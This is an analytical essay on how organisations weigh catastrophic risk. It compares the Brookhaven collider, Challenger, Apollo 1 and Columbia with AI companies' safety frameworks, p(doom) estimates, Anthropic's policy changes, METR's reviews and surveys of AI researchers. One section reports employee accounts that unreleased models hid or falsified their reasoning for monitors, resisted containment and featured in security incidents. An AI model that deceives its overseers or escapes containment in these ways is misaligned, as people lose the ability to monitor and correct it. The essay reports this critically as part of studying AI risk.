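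Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, avoided this difficulty by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the resulting strangelets would move slowly enough to fall into stars and make them explode. Astronomers see few such explosions, which limits how often collisions can produce strangelets that do this. The physicists put the chance of a catastrophe at Brookhaven below 2 in 100 million.

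Nobody had said beforehand what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent argued that these limits were much less reassuring than they seemed. With six billion people alive, a limit of 2 in 100 million allowed up to 120 deaths on average, and the Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit allowed up to 60,000. Kent argued that, to be consistent with official policy on radiation, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be no higher than about one in a million billion a year, even without counting the lives of future generations.

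Kent's figure of 120 was an upper limit on the expected deaths from the collider, not a prediction. The evidence could not rule out a risk that high, but the true risk may be zero. The panel relied mainly on its theoretical arguments and withdrew an early suggestion that the astronomical evidence was reassuring enough by itself.

Theory can also be wrong, as Ord and two colleagues stressed in a 2010 paper on CERN's larger collider. They split the chance of disaster into two parts:

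P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion if it is sound, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Several independent arguments bring the total down, which is one reason to value having both the theoretical argument and the one based on the Moon.

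Physicists again assessed the safety of physics experiments, and laboratories and the governments that fund them decided to go ahead. But the physicists published their reasoning, so outsiders like Kent could criticize it and opponents of CERN's collider could go to court, though without success. Everyone alive shared the risk, as at Trinity, but this time anyone interested could read about it. Both colliders have since run for years without harm.

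### What a p(doom) is

AI researchers have nothing comparable to the energy balance in air or the Moon's long exposure to cosmic rays to base an estimate on, but several prominent people in the field have still given figures. Axios reports figures from Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports one from Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who called it "ridiculously high".

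| Person | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | AI leads to human extinction |

The estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Amodei's 25% is for things going really badly, which could happen without killing everyone, so he is not necessarily more pessimistic about extinction than Nanda. Hubinger's figure covers only the next decade, and someone who expects the danger later could reasonably give a lower number for that period and a higher one overall. In September 2026 Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Business Insider that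 he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed everyone.

In the same article, the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks said that more senior employees at AI companies were generally more concerned. If he is right, this is the opposite of what Feynman found at NASA, where the people in charge saw the least danger. In that case, optimism among leaders can't fully explain why AI companies carry on.

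A p(doom) can be made to look like a calculation. In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith divided the danger of power-seeking AI into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. He put 65% on it being possible to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, 80% on people having strong incentives to build it, and 40% on safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. He gave the other three steps 65%, 40% and 95%. The product of the six probabilities is about 5%.

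The arithmetic is sound, but each of the six numbers is a judgement. Raising each by ten percentage points (capping the last at 100%) would give a total of 13%, and lowering each by ten points would give less than 2%. By 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own total to above 10%. Splitting the question into steps still helps, because people who disagree about the total can find out which step they disagree on.

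These figures will also be hard to check against later events. Feynman could compare NASA's claims with thousands of rocket launches, but there is only one future to observe. Someone who said 10% already thought humanity would most likely survive the next ten years, so its survival would not show that the estimate was wrong. Axios says a 10% figure may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Hubinger might therefore have meant that he can't rule out disaster, not that he has weighed the evidence and arrived at one in ten.

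Even so, a judgement can be a good reason to act. Kraft's fifty-fifty estimate was no better founded than a p(doom), but it was probably more useful to Susan Borman than an official reliability target. She still couldn't tell from it what odds NASA would have refused, and the four AI figures have the same limitation.

### Safety frameworks without a stated limit

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance. They wanted developers to state the highest probability they would accept for a described harm, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. A company that sets no explicit tolerance still accepts some risk through its choice of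 safeguards, but outsiders cannot see how much.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. None of the companies stated a risk tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability, or described how it would choose one.

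Some companies did define the harm. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Elon Musk's xAI set a lower threshold for misuse of its models, of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but set no tolerance for losing control of an AI. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and deliberately gave them no criteria for accepting risk. In these documents, the companies described which disasters they wanted to prevent, but not whether they would proceed at a 1% or 10% chance of one.

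Both studies come from SaferAI, so they are not independent of each other, and SaferAI helped one of the 12 companies write its framework. The studies cover published commitments, and a company may be more careful in practice. Companies have revised their frameworks since. But anyone can easily check that a number is missing, which is not true of a score of 34%.

A company could reasonably object that a numerical limit would be false precision. If nobody can calculate the chance of extinction, nobody can verify a promise to keep it below 0.1%, and managers under pressure might declare that they had met it, as NASA's did with 1 in 100,000. Apollo managed well without such calculations. The objection is stronger for a limit on extinction than for limits on events that companies can measure, such as how often a user gets past a model's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found almost no firm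 numbers for those either. They add that a stated tolerance makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards.

In aviation, the regulator sets the limit on risk. The Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1.2 in a million per hour, roughly 1,200 times that limit, and it applies to everyone rather than the people on one aircraft. The exact ratio means little because it compares a personal judgement with an engineering standard, but it does show how far these researchers think the world is from the level of safety required in aviation.

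Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the limit for AI too, through a democratic process. So far the law mostly requires companies to keep their own commitments. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating the frameworks they publish, but this does little to constrain a company whose framework promises little.

### Astronauts and everyone else

Anders and his two crewmates were military pilots who had chosen a dangerous career, knew the rocket's record and could have refused to fly. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher who died on Challenger, also volunteered, but volunteers can judge a danger only if someone describes it honestly. In *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Feynman (1986) complained that management's claims had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly in the Shuttle "as if it had attained the safety of an ordinary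 airliner". Astronauts, he wrote, "should know their risks, and we honor them for their courage". He believed that McAuliffe had understood the danger better than NASA's managers suggested.

By joining Apollo 8, Anders raised his chance of dying that Christmas from almost nothing to about a third, by his own estimate. An AI researcher who accepts a 10% chance of extinction hardly changes her own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by joining an AI company, because she would face nearly the same danger in another profession. Taking the job therefore does not require an astronaut's courage, though she may be brave in other ways, for instance by criticising her employer.

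The public has more information now than it had at the time of the Trinity test. Jacob Coxon's resignation post passed 150 million views within a week or so, according to The Next Web. The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors before its share sale that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But knowing the odds gave McAuliffe a choice only because she could stay on the ground. Investors who declined to buy Anthropic's shares would still be exposed to the risk from AI.

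## How warnings lose force inside ambitious projects

Christa McAuliffe and her six crewmates died on Challenger because of a fault that engineers had known about for more than four years. The night before the launch, the people who understood it best advised NASA not to fly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent ten years working out why the launch went ahead. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes how people can examine a warning carefully and carry on anyway.

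### How burned seals became acceptable

Morton Thiokol built the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but on the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them.

The engineers blamed small holes in the putty that shielded the rings and changed how they applied it. They also cut into other rings to see how much damage a joint could stand, and found that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held at three times the pressure inside a booster. The flight had done much less damage than that, so they judged the joint safe.

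That judgement set a precedent. When burned rings turned up again in 1984, the engineers compared them with damage they had already accepted. They asked whether the latest burn was within the known range, and no longer asked why gas reached the rings at all. Hond (2025) writes in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the repeated fixes seemed to work and the Shuttle kept returning. Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process, in which people come to treat repeated departures from a safety standard as acceptable. Feynman, who thought NASA's managers had wildly overstated the Shuttle's reliability, objected that nobody had designed the rings to erode, so erosion was "a clue that something was wrong".

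The safe flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Even at 12% per flight, such a run would happen about one time in twenty.

The evidence of danger grew in 1985. In January, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot that had blown past a ring. Thiokol told NASA that this might happen again on the next mission and that it was acceptable. After an April flight, engineers found that gas had burned through one ring and damaged its backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every flight that followed. In July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned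 his superiors that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a small team to improve the seals while the Shuttle kept flying.

### The teleconference

On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, 34 engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the rings by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended delaying the launch until the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. They expected the rings to be at about 29°F the next morning.

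Marshall's managers attacked the evidence. Thiokol's charts showed gas leaking past a ring at 53°F but also at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy asked. He later explained that he had objected to Thiokol inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. The most senior manager then told the head of engineering, who had supported them, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend launching and did not ask the engineers to vote. Ordinarily, a contractor had to show that a flight was safe, but Boisjoly later testified that this time the engineers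 had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe".

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. Their charts covered only flights with damaged rings, and nobody during the teleconference compared the temperatures of those flights with those of the undamaged flights. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included both groups and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four of the colder flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

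### Following the rules

The central argument of Vaughan's book on the Challenger launch, according to Psych Safety's summary, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, is that managers under pressure did not knowingly gamble with seven lives, contrary to what many people concluded. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan wrote that no one was playing "Russian roulette", because engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced both managers and engineers that it was safe to fly. She called the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

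The rules at Marshall required engineers to support a technical position with numbers. Boisjoly had photographs of soot and strongly suspected that cold made the rings stiff and slow to seal, but he could not say how much worse 29°F would be than 53°F. The managers who rejected his argument were applying a standard that he and his colleagues had applied to others. The rule normally protected astronauts from guesswork, but that night it favored the decision to fly because nobody had data from so cold a launch.

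Vaughan gave two further explanations for why nobody broke the pattern. The "culture of production" is a shared assumption that trading safety against cost and schedule is part of the job. SuperSummary quotes a sentence that describes such compromises as "normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike". "Structural secrecy" means that the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from people, even when nobody hides it. The managers in Alabama and Florida were on the telephone, so they could not see which of Thiokol's engineers still objected. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level, so the officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument.

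Boisjoly blamed the managers for the rest of his life, and Mulloy's outburst does sound like pressure. His account and Vaughan's can both be partly right, but they imply different remedies. NASA needed better managers if the ones it had were reckless, but if Vaughan is right, conscientious replacements would probably have approved the launch too.

Her theory is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Engineers accept hundreds of anomalies in any complicated machine, and most turn out to be harmless. An outside observer in 1984 could have seen that NASA was getting used to burned O-rings, but not that this anomaly would kill a crew.

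The Challenger accident is also hard to blame on heroic stories, because by 1986 NASA was presenting the Shuttle as routine transport. Investigators of the later Columbia accident listed the Shuttle's "mischaracterization" as operational rather than developmental among the causes, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. People who believed they were flying an experimental craft on a dangerous frontier might have been more alarmed by a burned seal.

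### Apollo 1 and the cost of caution

Apollo's engineers saw themselves as explorers, and they also grew used to the danger of filling spacecraft with pure oxygen, in which almost anything burns fiercely. Sixteen crewed flights in the earlier Mercury and Gemini programmes had used it without a fire. In 1966 an executive at General Electric warned Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, about the risk. Shea replied that NASA thought it had enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but would have problems if one did.

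On 27 January 1967, a fire in the cabin of Apollo 1 killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a countdown rehearsal. The hatch opened inwards, and the pressure inside held it shut. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel.

A broader warning had come more than a year before the fire. Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!* reports that North American Aviation still had no workable design two years after winning the spacecraft contract. General Samuel Phillips, Apollo's director, took a team to the company's California plant and sent its president a highly critical report in December 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*. In 1967 hearings covered by TIME's *Space Blind Spot*, Phillips testified that NASA had been so unhappy that it considered withdrawing part of the company's work. Yet James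 Webb, the head of NASA, apparently did not know the Phillips report existed until after the fire, according to NASA's history office. This is an example of what Vaughan later called structural secrecy.

The Phillips report dealt largely with poor management, late work and rising costs. It did not predict the fire, and a manager who read it could have decided that North American needed to hurry. NASA staff later called the mood of those months "go fever", an eagerness to launch that makes people see every problem as a delay. The flight director Gene Kranz recalled telling his team after the fire that they had been too keen on the schedule, and that none of them had stood up and said to stop.

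NASA then stopped flying crews for more than 20 months. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials, protected the wiring and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. The investigation also led to changes in testing, manufacturing and quality control, which NASA credits with making the spacecraft substantially safer. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences examined the causes of the fire and its effects on cost and schedule, and Congress kept funding the programme.

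The national goal of reaching the Moon had encouraged haste, but it also made the country willing to pay for repairs, because NASA could not get there in a spacecraft that burned on the ground. Kennedy's deadline, the end of the decade, left just enough time, and NASA could test its rockets without crews while it rebuilt the cabin. A heroic mission can therefore support caution when the danger threatens the mission's success and a delay would not make the mission fail.

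NASA agreed to pay for those changes because three people had died, and even then it learned only part of the lesson. Before Apollo 13, technicians found that an oxygen tank would not drain properly, so they boiled the oxygen off with the tank's heater. Managers reviewed the problem and kept the tank. The heat had ruined the insulation on the tank's wiring, and the tank exploded on the way to the Moon in 1970. Waiting until after the first accident to pay for reform would not work with an AI that could cause human extinction.

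### Did NASA learn from Challenger?

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint with a third ring and heaters, and no other Shuttle was lost to a seal failure. In January 2003, after 87 more missions, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. That year, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster* reported that investigators were asking why other lessons from Challenger had come "undone over time".

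The original design rules did not allow foam to hit the Shuttle. Foam came off on more than four-fifths of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" throughout the organisation that lacked sufficient engineering justification, while safety staff stayed silent. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers turned them down without evidence that the wing was dangerously damaged, which the images might have provided.

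NASA was again behind schedule. It had promised to launch a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date.

The record of foam strikes and refused requests for images before the Columbia accident fits Vaughan's theory well, since the same steps led to a second disaster with a different part. But the accident board's comparison of the two disasters is not an independent test of the theory. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter of the board's report, according to NASA's history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

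The board predicted that the next reforms would not last by themselves, because the new vigilance would "inevitably dissipate over time", as it does in many large organisations. NASA flew the Shuttle 22 more times without losing a crew before retiring it in 2011, too short a record to tell whether the board was right.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

AI companies have published their own safety standards, so outsiders can check whether the standards change. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The company removed that commitment in February 2026, with the unanimous approval of Dario Amodei and the board, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

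Anthropic's old policy tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too (Anthropic, 2026). Instead, it could show neither that the biological risk was low nor that it was high, which is the grey zone that Karnofsky describes. A laboratory study took so long that stronger models existed by the time it finished. The company added that governments had been slow to act and that it might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report, for example, judged the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

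The early steps of Vaughan's sequence fit this case only loosely. Like NASA, Anthropic had a worrying sign and an inconclusive analysis. But in 2025 it had responded to the uncertainty by adding safeguards before anyone proved that the models were dangerous, whereas managers on the eve of the Challenger launch treated uncertainty as permission to proceed.

The February change has a closer parallel in an earlier NASA decision. Shuttle rules required critical parts to have a backup. When engineers concluded that the second ring might not seal, NASA reclassified the joint and in 1983 signed a waiver, so that flying with it broke no rule. Anthropic likewise changed its rule before it had to choose between obeying it and stopping. But NASA's engineers did not feel that they were lowering a standard, whereas Anthropic debated the change, announced it and gave competition as a reason. Because Anthropic's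 decision was deliberate, it could be a mistake without being normalisation of deviance.

The burden of proof shifted more clearly. In the new policy, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer should have to make a strong argument that its systems will not cause a catastrophe. That puts the burden on those who want to proceed, as NASA's rules had. But Anthropic promises to follow its recommendation only if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. An employee who wants the company to stop now has to win arguments about both its models and its rivals.

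Some employees had apparently regarded the old promise as firm. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the change, recalled hearing from Anthropic staff more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. The company had already argued that it was being open about a promise it might not be able to keep. In place of the pause, it offered public safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and risk reports every three to six months.

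Those goals are a better test of Vaughan's theory than the February decision. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them "simply because we are unable to achieve them". If it misses one goal after another and replaces each with an easier one, the pattern will look much more like NASA's handling of the O-rings.

### A speed-up just below two

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because every other danger could then arrive sooner. In the February policy, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The July version also sets the threshold at a doubling, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

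METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gave Anthropic an early warning that its reasoning about this risk was incomplete. METR objected that the company's February report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, a more favorable response than Boisjoly's memo received.

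The public version of Anthropic's August report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

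METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

This is the closest of the 2026 cases to the O-rings. A burn of 0.053 inches was reassuring because it was below the limit of 0.095, and a speed-up of 1.97 sounded reassuring because it was below the limit of 2. In both cases the comparison distracted attention from a change that was worrying in itself. A speed-up is also much harder to measure than a burn. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores in October was about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company cannot know from such figures whether its speed-up is above or below 2.

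Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The filing came five days after METR's reviews, which suggests that outside scrutiny helped prompt the admission, though the company may have been preparing to make it anyway.

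Structural secrecy fits this case in an unusual way. As at NASA, the people inside knew more than the public, but Anthropic gave the outside organisation METR the private report, unreleased models' test scores and interviews with staff. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, Brinsa reports. The company's reason is serious if speed is the danger, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's word.

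Outside reviewers still provide a check that the Shuttle programme lacked. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They wrote that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. However, they had only the company's own internal report to work from.

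Anthropic also volunteered bad news. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, and disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. Normalisation of deviance cannot explain the gap, because people cannot get used to a fault they haven't found. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, praised the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose.

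### What employees fear about unreleased models

On 24 November Mills described a more direct conflict over how dangerous the newest models are. Sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst security incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

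Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to keep future models internal or stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

The sources' account contains the elements of a culture of production, with strong commercial pressure and a workforce divided over how to interpret the evidence. It gives no sign that employees have come to see the models' behaviour as normal, and many of them were alarmed enough to talk to a reporter. But keeping a model internal could function like a waiver if it let a company avoid asking whether the model was safe to use at all.

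The companies denied that they were ignoring the danger. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

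### When the leaders give the warning

NASA's warnings mostly stayed internal, and the public did not know about Boisjoly's memo, the Phillips report or the requests for pictures of Columbia's wing until people had died. AI companies' leaders, by contrast, announce the danger themselves. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, Mills reports.

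This openness removes one of the obstacles Vaughan described, but it creates another. People learn little from a warning they hear all the time. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's models are seriously dangerous. If the company's leaders would warn the public 90% of the time when the danger was serious and 80% of the time when it was not, hearing a warning should raise the outsider's estimate only to 22%. If they would warn only 10% of the time when the danger was not serious, the same warning should raise it to 69%.

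The reaction to METR's findings suggests that many people had stopped listening to insiders' warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that the findings surprised anyone, since insiders had been "shouting from the rooftops" that their secret information was grim. People changed their minds when an outside group with access to the data said much the same thing. They may have been right to wait for outside confirmation, because company leaders gain from making their technology sound powerful.

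Inside a company, a warning can become one of the reasons for doing the work, as it did at Robert Wilson's meeting. A researcher who sees herself as a guardian may be right to treat greater danger as a reason to stay, so continuing does not prove that she ignored the warning. But if no warning could change her decision, she has made warnings part of her reasons for working without heeding them.

A guardian finds it harder to treat warnings about her own company as reasons to stay. Her case for staying depends on her employer being more careful than its rivals. News that AI in general is more dangerous can strengthen that case, but news that her employer has understated a risk or missed a broken safeguard weakens it. METR's reviews were warnings of this second kind, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish them.

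The clearest sign that a company has heeded a warning is a decision to give up something because of it. By that standard, Anthropic's delay to a training run counts for more than Altman's post or Hubinger's, and the February policy change counts against Anthropic. OpenAI's new requirements will count when they keep it from selling a model.

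## What surveys of AI researchers show about risk

The employees who told Axios they feared their companies' unreleased models may not be typical, since worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Surveys should give a better idea of how common such fears are, but the two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In one, half of respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. In the other, about 3% named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, as their biggest worry.

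### Two large surveys

Katja Grace led the earlier survey for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. She explains in the group's *FAQ* that it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and paid respondents about $50 each. Social scientists at University College London (UCL) ran the later survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They randomly sampled researchers with recent AI papers in an online archive and did not pay respondents.

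| | Grace's survey | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| People in the results | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% | About 4% |
| Question | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median of 5% | 3.4% named existential risk |

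O'Donovan and his co-authors report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the results mostly describe academics rather than the people who train frontier models. Tech Brew (2025) notes that the respondents answered before models that reason at length appeared.

In the UCL survey, 54% of respondents said AI's benefits were greater than its risks, 33% said the two were roughly equal and 9% said the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the public thought the risks were greater.

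Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. Grace ran another round in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results "should be out soon". In June 2026 her group's website still described them as "coming soon".

### The dispute over wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read Grace's questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning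 researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey included questions about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it.

Dietterich's complaint about assumptions doesn't apply to the main extinction questions, because none of them required respondents to assume anything about future machines. Grace's team wrote three versions and gave each respondent one at random. The first asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the third repeated the first but covered only the next 100 years.

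The answers show that wording matters. The median probability was 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way, and 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI. The second probability can't logically be higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so the group's answers were inconsistent even though no individual's were.

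Changing the question format may affect estimates far more. Grace cites a 2023 study in which researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance that lightning kills someone, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These participants' estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

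O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that this treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how much they disagree, and leaves no room for other ideas of what counts as a risk. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but thinks they are still worth collecting. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and she argues that the survey showed this was false, even if every individual figure is a poor guess.

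Critics also suspect that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Some bias could remain among the 85% who never answered. About half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. If such researchers were twice as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up about a third of everyone invited. The median estimate would then be below 5%, but a large minority of the field would still put the risk at 5% or more.

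*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended an event on AI existential risk at Harvard. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the first version of Grace's question. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, and two years of rapid AI progress had passed, but people who chose to attend would probably have given high estimates anyway.

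Grace's best evidence against such a bias is that the median was also 5% among people who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts takes this to show that the result did not come from people who were already very worried about AI. But 5% may be what people write when they have no real opinion and don't want to rule something out.

Grace in turn criticises the UCL survey for its lower response rate, for leaving out a fifth of the completed questionnaires and for not checking whether the people who did not respond differed from those who did. Neither survey provides much evidence about the staff of the frontier AI companies, who are a small part of both samples.

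### How both results can be true

Suppose 100 researchers each think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of causing widespread misinformation. Their median estimate for extinction would be 5%, but all 100 might answer "misinformation" if asked what worries them most.

The UCL team also counted existential risk narrowly. It sorted the written answers into 51 categories and counted worries about alignment and control, which 4.0% of respondents mentioned, separately. Together, the two categories cover at most 7.4% of respondents. No single worry dominated. One respondent wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software," and the most common worry, malicious use, was mentioned by 10.6%.

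Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still have a substantial fear of disaster. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So about a third of all respondents were optimists who saw a serious danger. Many of them could also have told UCL that the benefits outweigh the risks.

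Researchers answer very differently when asked a milder question. Severin Field, who later led the interviews with 25 leading researchers, surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. It is easy to agree that people should be concerned, whereas someone asked for their one greatest worry will name extinction only if it worries them more than everything else.

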